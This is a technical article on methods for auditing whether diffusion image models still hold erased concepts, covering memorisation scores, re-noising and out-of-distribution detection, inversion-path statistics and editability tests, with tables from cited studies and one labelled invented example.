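They tested the measure on two models with known memorised pictures. For a CIFAR-10 model, they compared 99 training pictures that had turned up among a million random samples with 1,000 other training pictures, which they treated as normal. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they compared 76 pictures that earlier work had shown to be memorised with 50 random pictures. The table gives the chance that the measure ranks a random memorised picture above a random normal one, and then the share of memorised pictures it catches when it wrongly flags 1% of normal ones.

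| Measure | CIFAR-10 model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising loss | 0.981, 41.4% | 1.000, 100% (with captions) |
| InvMM, with training captions | | 1.000, 100% |
| InvMM, without captions | 0.997, 89.9% | 0.994, 84.2% |

InvMM detects more than twice as many memorised pictures as the denoising loss on CIFAR-10. It has no advantage on Stable Diffusion when the captions are available, because the denoising loss already detects them perfectly. InvMM scores fell, as expected, when Ma and colleagues trained models for longer or put more copies of a picture in the training data.

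Without a caption, the method fits a prompt along with the noise by adjusting a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position in the prompt, about 3.7 million numbers in total. The result is a blend of words that no one could type, and replacing the blends with actual words produced completely unrelated pictures. The score measures only the divergence of the noise, so it leaves out any information about the picture that ends up in the prompt. This is the problem of extra parameters again, and it needs the same control as textual inversion.

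The search also failed for more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, never producing a successful q even with no penalty, although plain DDIM inversion reconstructs pictures of this kind well. Ma and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to memorise everything. The copy detector also made many mistakes on such tiny pictures, and they corrected these mistakes by hand. With models trained on faces, they obtained nearly identical copies of some pictures that weren't in the training data, and some of these had lower scores than training pictures. So a low score supports the generation claim without establishing the training claim.

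A model that draws churches well can still have a very high score for every individual photograph of a church. To measure a concept instead, an auditor could replace the copy detector with a church classifier and look for the broadest distribution of latents that reliably produces an image of any church. A low score would then mean that the model draws churches from ordinary noise at a meaningful rate, which is the ability that erasure was supposed to remove.

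## Adding noise and letting the model denoise again

Inversion reconstructs a picture from one exact latent, which can hold all the information in the picture. In re-noising, the auditor mixes the picture with fresh random noise up to some level and has the model denoise the mixture. The noise permanently destroys some of the picture's information, so the model has to replace it using what it learned in training. A church that still appears after heavy re-noising is therefore better evidence than one reconstructed through inversion, but the result depends on how much noise the auditor adds and how simple the picture is.

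### A point at 10 that comes back as 5

In the earlier Gaussian model with s = 1, inversion returns a value of 10 unchanged, although it lies ten standard deviations from the mean. Re-noising the same value to ᾱ_t = 0.5 gives

z_t = √0.5 · 10 + √0.5 · ε ≈ 7.07 + 0.71 · ε

Given z_t and the training data, the best estimate of the original is √ᾱ_t · z_t, which averages 0.707 × 7.07 = 5. The random sampler of Ho and colleagues also returns 5 on average, halfway between the original value and the training mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. A typical value of 1 comes back as 0.5 on average, a shift smaller than the standard deviation.

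The pull is weaker with a deterministic sampler. From the same noisy point, DDIM with small steps returns 7.07 on average, because it leaves every point where it is in this model. In any Gaussian model, if the random sampler keeps a fraction k of the original value on average, the deterministic sampler keeps √k.

Re-noising also shows that a denoiser that always outputs zero can't remove noise, even though it reconstructs every picture perfectly after inversion. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, it returns the picture plus static with a standard deviation of 1, about as large as the typical values in an autoencoder latent. The dog model would do much better on a lightly re-noised church, since removing a little static requires only knowledge of general regularities such as edges and smooth surfaces. Under heavy noise, those regularities are no longer enough to determine the picture.

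### Faces that turn into dogs

A parameter called η sets how much fresh noise each sampling step adds, from none at η = 0 (DDIM) to the amount used by the original random sampler at η = 1. Zhu and colleagues inverted a human face through their dog model, then sampled from the resulting latent with increasing values of η. In the pictures they show, the face gradually became more like a dog, but they report no scores for this change.

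The Gaussian model behaves the same way. If sampling starts from a latent of 10 at the final noise level, the deterministic sampler returns 10. With η = 1 and the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, sampling preserves only about 0.006 of the latent's value, so the output averages about 0.06 and is practically a fresh sample from the training distribution.

Zhu and colleagues tested a dog model on cats and churches, neither of which it had learned, and found that the churches, though less like dogs, withstood more randomness than the cats. They argue that the latents of similar subjects are harder to separate from those of the training pictures, so the sampler falls back into the training domain more easily. Cats may also drift sooner because a few changes to the ears and muzzle turn a cat into a dog, while no small change turns a church into one. A model that had learned castles but not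 churches might turn a church into a castle quite early and leave a galaxy recognisable for longer. An auditor who took slow drift as a sign of familiarity would then conclude that the model had learned galaxies better than churches.

### Reconstruction from a hundred noise levels

In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) used a four-step re-noising method to detect pictures unlike a model's training data.

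1. Train a diffusion model on the familiar pictures.
2. Mix each test picture with noise at 100 evenly spaced levels, and denoise each mixture.
3. Compare each result with the original, using both the mean squared error between pixels and LPIPS, the measure based on an image classifier's features.
4. Convert each of the 200 measurements into standard deviations from the average for a validation set at the same level, then average them.

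The table gives the chance that a method ranks a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The single-level column uses an adapted version of an earlier method, which adds noise up to step 250 of 1,000 and measures only pixel error.

| Training pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | One level, pixel error | 100 levels, pixel error | 100 levels, LPIPS | 100 levels, both |
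|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Celebrity faces | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind, upside down | 0.542 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Celebrity faces | The same kind, upside down | 0.781 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.933 |
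| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

The upside-down faces are the most convincing result. Turning a picture upside down doesn't change its colours or contrast and hardly affects its complexity, so simplicity can't explain the score of 0.933. The model must have learned which way up faces go. A likelihood test based on Glow scored only 0.579 on the same task. When Graham and colleagues mirrored the faces from left to right, re-noising scored 0.503, as expected, because a mirrored face is as ordinary as the original.

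The score for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs is only 0.632. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles in many positions, so the model has learned less about which way up they should be. Stable Diffusion's training data are far more varied, so the signal could be weaker there too.

Medical images gave better results. Graham and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six kinds of scan, such as chest X-rays and breast MRI, and tested it on the other five. The lowest score at either of two picture sizes was 0.993. But the six kinds of scan look very different from one another, so telling them apart, such as a hand from a head, is easier than distinguishing similar subjects like churches and castles.

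### Choosing the noise levels

The amount of noise sets how much information about the picture reaches the sampler. If the original numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the noisy version carries at most

½ · log₂(1 / (1 − ᾱ_t)) bits per number

At ᾱ_t = 0.5 this is half a bit per dimension, or 8,192 bits for a Stable Diffusion latent. At ᾱ_t = 0.01 the total is about 120 bits, roughly a tenth of what the longest prompt can hold. Graham and colleagues describe re-noising as an information bottleneck that the tester can adjust without retraining the model. Too little noise lets unfamiliar pictures through unchanged, and too much turns even familiar ones into different pictures.

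No single noise level suits every part of a picture. Suppose the training pictures have a standard deviation s of 10 in broad layout, 1 in medium-sized shapes, and 0.1 in fine texture. The table shows the fraction of an unusual feature that the random sampler keeps on average, k = ᾱ_t s² / (ᾱ_t s² + 1 − ᾱ_t).

| Noise level | Layout (s = 10) | Shapes (s = 1) | Texture (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
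| Light (ᾱ_t = 0.99) | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |
| Medium (ᾱ_t = 0.5) | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Heavy (ᾱ_t = 0.01) | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

Light noise tests only the texture of an image. A picture of a church with ordinary stone but an upside-down tower would be reconstructed almost unchanged. Testing the layout takes heavy noise, which also destroys the original texture, whether or not it was familiar.

Graham and colleagues saw a similar progression in a model trained on house numbers. Its reconstructions of new house numbers still resembled the originals after noising to step 500 or 600. Its reconstructions of unfamiliar pictures started to differ from the originals at step 100 and barely resembled them by step 400. Above about step 700, the outputs looked more like new samples than reconstructions, whatever the input. The useful range for this model was therefore roughly steps 100 to 600. These pictures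 were only 32 pixels wide. The range should extend to stronger noise in larger pictures because their large features remain visible for longer.

An auditor can use fewer than 100 levels. Using 25 lowered the average score by only 0.006 and cut the number of network runs from 5,050 to 1,225. Using 13 lowered the score by 0.015, and with fewer than that, performance dropped substantially.

### The shape of the inversion path

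A detector can also use the inversion path without reconstructing anything. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduced DiffPath, which inverts a picture in 10 steps and records the noise the model predicts at each step. In the simplified form of the probability-flow ODE, dy/dσ = ε_θ, the size of this prediction is the picture's rate of change along the path. The change in the prediction from one step to the next measures how sharply the path curves.

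The full version of DiffPath reduces these two quantities to six numbers by summing their first, second and third powers over the path. It fits a probability distribution to the six numbers for a set of reference pictures, and flags a new picture as unfamiliar if its numbers are improbable under that distribution. The odd powers matter because they preserve sign. A simpler version that used only the overall amount of curvature couldn't tell CIFAR-10 photographs from their colour negatives at all, scoring 0.500, while the full version scored 0.994.

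Heng and colleagues ran the same tests with models trained on different pictures. In each column heading, the reference set comes first and the unfamiliar set second. CIFAR-100 contains photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, but of other subjects.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Faces / CIFAR-10 | Faces / textures | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
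| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.719 | 0.950 | 0.604 | 0.853 |
| House numbers | 0.742 | 0.706 | 0.961 | 0.579 | 0.838 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.590 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.964 | 0.580 | 0.850 |
| None (random weights) | 0.338 | 0.577 | 0.381 | 0.538 | 0.501 |

The untrained network does no better than guessing on average, so the statistics depend on training. But the training data needn't include the subjects in the test. The model trained on house numbers separates faces from close-up textures with a score of 0.961, though its training data contained neither. DiffPath uses the model to measure how a picture differs from the reference set, so an equally high score for telling churches from parachutes wouldn't show that the model had learned either.

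Comparing rows is more useful to an auditor. On faces against CIFAR-10 photographs, the model trained on faces scores 0.998 and the other three trained models between 0.706 and 0.807. Familiarity with the reference pictures seems to help, but an auditor could detect this only by running models with and without that familiarity on the same task. DiffPath also does poorly on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the two sets differ in subject more than in appearance, and erasure audits usually need exactly this kind of distinction. (It is also the detector whose near-perfect score on celebrity pictures turned out to depend on blur.)

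Later work is less useful for auditing a finished generator. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds noise to a network's internal representations of pictures instead of to the pixels, so, like the method of Ding and colleagues, it doesn't test the image generator itself. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) proposes Diverging Flows, which shapes the generator's paths during training to make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. DiffPath, which uses no such training, still scored marginally higher in the paper's tests on scientific data.

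### Checking the energy along the path

Untrained denoisers have a distinctive fault that a much simpler statistic can detect. If z_t were the original picture mixed with fresh noise, its squared norm would average

m_t = ᾱ_t · ‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · D

where D is the number of values in the array. The first term comes from the picture and the second from the noise, since the squares of D standard Gaussian numbers add up to D on average. The product of picture and noise averages zero. Xiang and colleagues call the squared norm the latent's energy, and measure how far it is from this expectation in standard deviations:

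r_t = (‖z_t‖² − m_t) / √v_t, with v_t = 2(1 − ᾱ_t)² · D + 4ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖z_0‖²

For example, an image of a church might have an autoencoder latent with 16,384 values and a norm of 128. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, the expected energy is 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 157. The denoiser that always outputs zero shrinks the latent to an energy of 8,192, so r_t is about −52.

When Xiang and colleagues inverted pictures through Stable Diffusion 1.4, the energy rose roughly as expected. With random weights in the denoiser, it collapsed. They then added a penalty based on this statistic to the inversion, which searches for each z_t by gradient descent. The penalty applies only when r_t falls below −10, and not when there is too much energy, because only too little energy had accompanied false reconstructions. They also replaced the first tenth of the inversion with a single addition of fresh noise,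 since inversion is unreliable near the clean picture and the statistic is too sensitive there.

With the untrained denoiser, the fresh noise alone cut the rate of recognisable reconstructions from 88% to 60% for Taylor Swift and from 60% to 28% for Van Gogh's style. Adding the penalty brought both to 0%, though with only 50 pictures per concept, the true rates could be as high as about 6%. The penalty probably works because the untrained denoiser can reproduce a picture accurately only from a collapsed path. Raising the energy moves the latent off that path, so sampling no longer leads back to the picture.

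This rules out collapsed paths, but it doesn't rule out trained models that lack the concept, or even every trivial model. The denoiser from earlier that learned only the mean and standard deviation of its data leaves the church's latent unchanged, so the energy is 16,384 at every level and r_t is exactly zero.

The dog model is a more realistic test. At the final noise level, m_t is practically equal to D, so the statistic is effectively the earlier test of the noise latent's norm. Estimates based on Zhu and colleagues' measurements put r_t at about −18 for dogs and −5 for radiation fields, so with a tolerance of 10 the search would penalise the dogs and accept the radiation fields. The tolerance was meant for Stable Diffusion's smaller latents, but no other value would make the search penalise the radiation fields more than the dogs.

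### Simple pictures that survive and familiar ones that change

Re-noising, like likelihood, is biased toward simple pictures. When Graham and colleagues measured only pixel error, the CIFAR-10 model scored 0.402 on house numbers, even with all 100 levels. A score below 0.5 means the model usually reconstructed the unfamiliar house numbers more accurately than new photographs of the kind it had learned. House numbers consist mostly of smooth areas, which a model can restore without having learned any digits.

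The photographs changed because they were detailed. When noise wipes out the leaves of a tree, even a model that has learned trees very well will draw different leaves. This increases the pixel error, although the model has done what it was trained to do. LPIPS is less sensitive to such changes, and using it raised the score on house numbers to 0.985. On celebrity faces, however, it did no better than guessing, while pixel error scored 0.703.

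Results like these are also hard to reproduce. When Heng and colleagues ran Graham and colleagues' published code with their own models, the method scored 0.390 on house numbers instead of 0.979. They also tested a method that masks parts of a picture instead of adding noise. It scored 0.992 on house numbers and 0.557 on celebrity faces.

For an erasure audit, it makes more sense to check whether the output still shows a church than whether it matches the original in every detail. A classifier can check this, but the result depends on the noise level. After light noise, almost any trained model will return a church. After very heavy noise and with no prompt, even a model that generates churches well will usually return something else, because churches are a small part of what it has learned.

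The auditor should therefore run the tested model and a model never taught churches on the same pictures with the same noise, at many noise levels. Suppose a classifier recognises churches in 97% of both models' outputs after light noise and 1% of both after heavy noise, but after medium noise in 70% of the tested model's outputs and 35% of the other model's. Only the medium-noise result is evidence that the tested model has the concept, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for each picture recognised as a church. The 35% matters as much as the 70%, because medium noise leaves the outline of a tower and a roof, and a model that has learned only castles and town halls may turn that outline into something the classifier accepts as a church.

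## Whether the reconstructed image can be edited

Re-noising tests how a model fills in what it has lost, and an auditor can also keep the whole noise latent and try to edit the picture. For example, after a model reconstructs a photograph of a church under a clear sky, the auditor can sample again from the same latent with "in the snow" added to the prompt, or move the latent in a direction that adds snow to other pictures. If the model has separated the building from the ground and the sky, snow should settle on the roof and the grass while the windows stay unchanged. If the latent is only a code for pixels, the picture should stay the same or change in ways that make no sense.

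A denoiser that always outputs zero fails this test, because it ignores the prompt and returns the same church every time. But a slightly less trivial one can pass. Suppose a denoiser ignores the picture and outputs one fixed array d_c for each prompt c. Inverting an autoencoder latent z_0 under prompt c and sampling under prompt c′ gives

z_0 + σ_T · (d_c − d_c′)

where σ_T is the ratio of noise to signal at the final level, about 14.6 for Stable Diffusion. The new prompt adds the same overlay to every picture. If the overlay is orange, "at sunset" works equally well on churches, dogs and static. An edit is therefore useful evidence only if the right change depends on what the picture shows and where.

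### Close copies that edit badly

The idea of judging an inversion by its edits comes from work on GANs. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing*, argued that matching pixels isn't enough, because the recovered latent should also fit what the generator has learned. (Their lead author is Jiapeng Zhu, not the Zhu who led the work on the dog model.) They trained an encoder E on real photographs while keeping the generator G fixed, then searched for a latent z that reproduced each picture. The search included a penalty

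λ · ‖z − E(G(z))‖

which is large when z differs from the latent that the encoder would assign to the same output. With λ = 0, they got the closest reconstructions of faces, but adding glasses worked relatively poorly. With λ = 40, the glasses looked better and the reconstructions got worse. They settled on 2.

At that setting, the penalised search reconstructed faces with a mean squared error of 0.030, compared with 0.026 for a search that only matched the picture. Its edited faces still had a better FID, 76 against 84. The gap was much larger for towers, 58 against 113, and the penalised search also reconstructed those pictures more closely. When Jiapeng Zhu and colleagues tried to add clouds to the sky using latents from the unpenalised search, the tower blurred too, much as it would with a fixed overlay.

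They also inverted a bedroom image through a model trained on faces. The unconstrained search reproduced the bedroom, while the penalised one left a visible face outline. They call reusing knowledge of faces to represent a bedroom "ill-defined", and argue that the closer copy is overfitting and wouldn't support meaningful edits. An auditor would want evidence that the copy can't be meaningfully edited, but they didn't measure this. They report editing scores only for faces and towers, each edited with a model trained on that subject.

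*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between distortion and editability. Tov and colleagues generated a car from an ordinary StyleGAN latent, then inverted the picture into an enlarged latent space, which gives closer reconstructions. The two latents gave similar cars, but the same edits warped the car from the inverted latent.

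The same model had generated the car, so the bad edits show that the inversion found a poor latent, not that the model lacked the concept. Searching longer can make this worse. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that more optimisation steps on a picture reduced the reconstruction error but made the result less editable.

Tov and colleagues then compared two encoders, one trained only to reproduce the input closely and one also trained to stay near ordinary latents. They showed 87 people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic. For reconstructed faces, 56% chose the second encoder, and for edited faces, 86% did, although the second encoder had a higher pixel error (0.05 against 0.03). The first encoder had the better FID for edited faces, so an auditor shouldn't rely on FID alone. People also judged only realism,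 and a face can look realistic after the wrong edit.

### Edits from inverted diffusion latents

Staniszewski and colleagues ran a similar comparison on diffusion models. They generated pictures from 1,280 prompts, inverted them with plain DDIM inversion, and sampled again from the inverted noise under different prompts. As a baseline, they also sampled from the true starting noise under the new prompts. The table shows how well each result matches its prompt, as measured by CLIP, and its structural similarity to the source picture, which is 1 for identical pictures.

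| Measure | DiT, true noise | DiT, inverted | Deepfloyd IF, true noise | Deepfloyd IF, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to new prompt | 0.681 | 0.662 | 0.649 | 0.614 |
| Match to old prompt | 0.465 | 0.480 | 0.273 | 0.353 |
| Similarity to source picture | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Edits from the inverted latents follow the new prompt less well and keep more of the old picture. Staniszewski and colleagues count both as faults because they want latents that respond freely to a new prompt. "Editable" can also mean that the rest of the picture stays the same, and an auditor who wants that would count the higher similarity in the bottom row as an advantage.

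The problem is worst in plain areas, where the inverted latents vary too little. When Deepfloyd IF generated pictures from a new prompt, areas that had been plain in the source image took 16.7% fewer bits to store if sampling started from the inverted latent instead of the true noise. In other areas, the difference was 6.7%. A model that can draw clouds might therefore fail to add them to the clear sky in an inverted image of a church.

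Replacing the first two of 50 inversion steps with ordinary random noising cut the shortfall in plain areas to 2.7%. It also improved interpolation, which blends two latents and samples from the result. When Staniszewski and colleagues blended pairs of true noises, picture quality stayed the same throughout the blend. With inverted latents, quality and variety fell towards the middle, but replacing the two steps largely prevented this.

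With SDXL, they compared several inversion methods on 2,000 generated pictures. The CLIP scores here are multiplied by 100.

| Inversion | Reconstruction PSNR (dB) | Match to new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True noise | | 73.3 |
| Plain DDIM | 27.6 | 69.6 |
| ReNoise, 50 steps | 25.6 | 69.9 |
| DPMSolver-2, 25 steps | 24.8 | 71.2 |
| DDIM, first 2% of steps replaced | 27.1 | 70.2 |

The method that reconstructs images most faithfully follows new prompts less well than the least faithful one. Every row used the same SDXL weights, so these differences come from the inversion, not from what SDXL has learned.

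A model can fail an editing test even on a picture it generated, when the starting noise is known exactly. Kulikov, Kleiner and colleagues (2024) point out in *FlowEdit* that changing the prompt in such cases commonly fails to preserve the picture's structure.

### What editing benchmarks measure

Recent editing papers mostly use PIE-Bench, which *Consistent-Inversion* (2026) describes as 700 images covering ten types of edit, such as changing an object, its colour, its pose or the background. Each image comes with a source prompt, a target prompt and a mask marking the region to edit. Researchers usually measure preservation outside the mask with PSNR and similar scores, and measure the edit by the CLIP similarity between the result and the target prompt.

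*Diffusion Image Editing via Asynchronous Token Decoding* (2026) reports results for two editors, MasaCtrl and PnP, that both start from an inversion method called Direct Inversion. The scores rank the editors differently: MasaCtrl preserved the background slightly better, at 21.8 dB against 21.4 dB, but PnP matched the text better inside the edited region, with a CLIP score of 22.6 against 21.4. Since the editors share an inversion method, most of the difference probably comes from the editing step.

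The text match can also mislead. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) warns that CLIP's text-match score for a whole picture can rise while parts that should have stayed the same change. It therefore multiplies text match by background preservation for each picture. This is sensible for ranking editors but less so for an audit, because a picture that ignored the prompt can get the same combined score as one that lost its background.

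Scores from different models are also hard to compare. *Consistent-Inversion* reports its results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 separately and doesn't rank them against each other. An erased model and its original are easier to compare because they have the same architecture, provided the auditor uses the same editing procedure for both.

### Copied features and borrowed masks

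Many editors get good preservation scores by copying. They run the reconstruction alongside the edit and feed some of its internal activity into the edited picture, often from the self-attention layers, through which each part of an image draws on the other parts. The church then keeps its layout because the editor copied it from the reconstruction. The amount of copying also matters. *Conditioning Matters* (2026) found that the choice of steps at which an editor manipulates attention strongly influences the result.

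*DirectEdit* (2026) is an unusually clear example of reconstruction by copying. During inversion, it stores the change in the array at each step. During sampling, it adds that change back before running the denoiser. The denoiser then receives the same input as it did during inversion and makes the same prediction, so sampling undoes each inversion step and reconstructs the image exactly. Like stored noise maps, these stored changes allow exact reconstruction with any network, trained or untrained.

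Yet exact reconstruction doesn't produce clean edits. *DirectEdit* notes that the target prompt can still cause unintended changes, and adds two remedies. It copies values from the reconstruction's attention layers, and it replaces everything outside a mask with the reconstruction at each step:

z_edit ← (1 − M) · z_source + M · z_edit

M is 1 inside the region to edit and 0 outside. A multimodal language model identifies the kind of edit the prompt calls for and finds the region, and a separate segmentation network traces the object's outline. In an edit to a church's roof, these two networks would locate the roof. The background would stay intact even if the image generator did not represent what the background showed.

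An auditor should turn off such aids, or at least apply them equally to every model compared. Otherwise, a high background PSNR mostly measures how well the editor copies.

### Editing without inversion

Some methods edit a photograph without computing its noise latent. FlowEdit (Kulikov et al.) works with flow models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which predict the direction in which to move a noisy image at each noise level. FlowEdit starts with a copy of the photograph and edits it step by step, from high noise levels to low.

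1. Mix x with fresh random noise to get z_source.
2. Set z_target = y + z_source − x, so that both arrays contain the same noise.
3. Compute the difference in predicted direction, V(z_target, target prompt) − V(z_source, source prompt).
4. Move y a short way along this difference.

The two predictions remove roughly the same noise, so the difference between them comes mainly from the prompts. Kulikov and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of cats and turned them into dogs using both FlowEdit and inversion. The FlowEdit dogs stayed closer to the original cats, and scored better when both sets were compared with dogs the model had generated directly.

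*DirectEdit* objects that FlowEdit's random noise introduces errors of its own and makes it hard to stay faithful to the source image. But FlowEdit weakens the argument from editing even if some inversion methods work better. If a model can turn a photographed cat into a dog without inverting the photo into a noise latent, a successful edit after inversion doesn't show that the latent had captured the cat.

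The formula also shows that even an untrained network can preserve the photograph perfectly. If the source and target prompts are the same, with the same guidance, z_target equals z_source at the first step, so the difference is zero and stays zero. The method then returns the photograph exactly, even with random weights. A network that ignores its prompt does the same under any pair of prompts, so it would get a perfect preservation score without making any edit.

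Turning a cat into a dog requires a representation of dogs, but a model that had never learned about cats might manage it from the outline of a furry, four-legged animal. Similarly, turning a church into a castle mainly tests whether the model represents castles. Turning a castle into a church does require a representation of churches, but it mostly tests the model's response to the prompt "a church", and erasure methods train the model not to generate churches from that prompt.

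### Editing pictures unlike the training data

The control works only if a model can't sensibly edit what it hasn't learned. Ramachandran and colleagues claim that diffusion models trained on faces can edit pictures of other things. They edited a picture, inverted the original and the edited version, and moved gradually from one latent to the other. If the pictures in between changed steadily, they counted the edit as a straight path in the latent space.

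Ramachandran and colleagues then measured whether the same manipulation pointed in the same direction for different pictures. For three manipulations (blurring, turning the picture grey and adding a white box), the directions were 4 to 7 degrees apart on average in the diffusion models, compared with 51 to 64 degrees in SPHInX, a GAN method. They could also average the directions from several pairs and apply the result to new pictures.

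This does challenge the control, but blur, greyscale and white boxes require no knowledge of what a picture shows. The steady change between two versions is even weaker evidence. If a denoiser always outputs zero, each latent is a copy of its picture with smaller pixel values, so blending two latents cross-fades the two pictures. The first picture turns smoothly into the second because someone has already made the second. Applying an averaged direction to a new picture is better evidence, and measuring the same angles between the raw pictures would show how much the diffusion models add.

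Ramachandran and colleagues also show changes of pose, expression and shape, but don't measure how well these carry over to new pictures. For three harder tasks, they trained a small network on landscape photographs to convert one latent into another. It restored colour, filled holes and enlarged pictures from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 pixels, scoring about 32 dB on each task. The enlargement result is surprising and needs independent confirmation, because the small picture has only 192 colour values and the output has 196,608, yet the score is about the same as for reconstructing pictures in their other tests. The added network's success also wouldn't show that the face model had learned about landscapes, because the network itself was trained on them.

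### A fairer editing test

If someone has tried to erase parachutes from a model, a useful edit would depend on how parachutes work. For example, if the canopy loses its air, the fabric should fold and the lines should go slack. The prompt should describe this without the word "parachute", since the erasure may have disabled the word but left the rest of the concept intact. The auditor should also include general edits, such as darkening the sky, to measure how well each model can edit images overall.

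Researchers should run the same edits through the original model, the erased model and a model never taught parachutes, with identical inversion, guidance and number of steps, and no masks or copied attention. People who don't know which model made each picture can judge whether the requested change happened. A separate score should measure how well the rest of the image is preserved, by comparing the area outside the edit with the same model's unedited reconstruction. This comparison removes most of the error that the autoencoder and the inversion already introduced.

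Here is an invented set of results for the collapsing canopy. The first two rows are extreme cases that need no inversion.

| Procedure | Change succeeded | Rest preserved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the picture unchanged | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Draw a new picture from the target prompt | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Edit with the never-taught model | 65% | 70% | 40% |
| Edit with the erased model | 80% | 72% | 60% |

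Averaging the first two scores would give about 50% to a procedure that does nothing and nearly as much to one that discards the photograph. Counting only pictures that pass on both gives these procedures 0% and 1%. The erased model succeeds 1.5 times as often as the never-taught one, so each successful edit is modest evidence that the erased model has kept something about parachutes.

The erased model could still have that lead because it is better at editing in general. If it succeeds on 85% of general edits and the never-taught model succeeds on 83%, general ability accounts for about 2 of the 20 points, and the remaining 18 are specific to parachutes. If the models' success rates on general edits also differ by 20 points, the test provides no evidence of the concept.

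When an edit fails on the erased model, the auditor should first try it on the original model. If the canopy doesn't collapse there either, the editing procedure is too weak to show whether the erasure worked. If the edit fails only on the erased model, the auditor should try another inversion method, such as one that replaces the first step or two with random noise, before concluding that the concept is gone.
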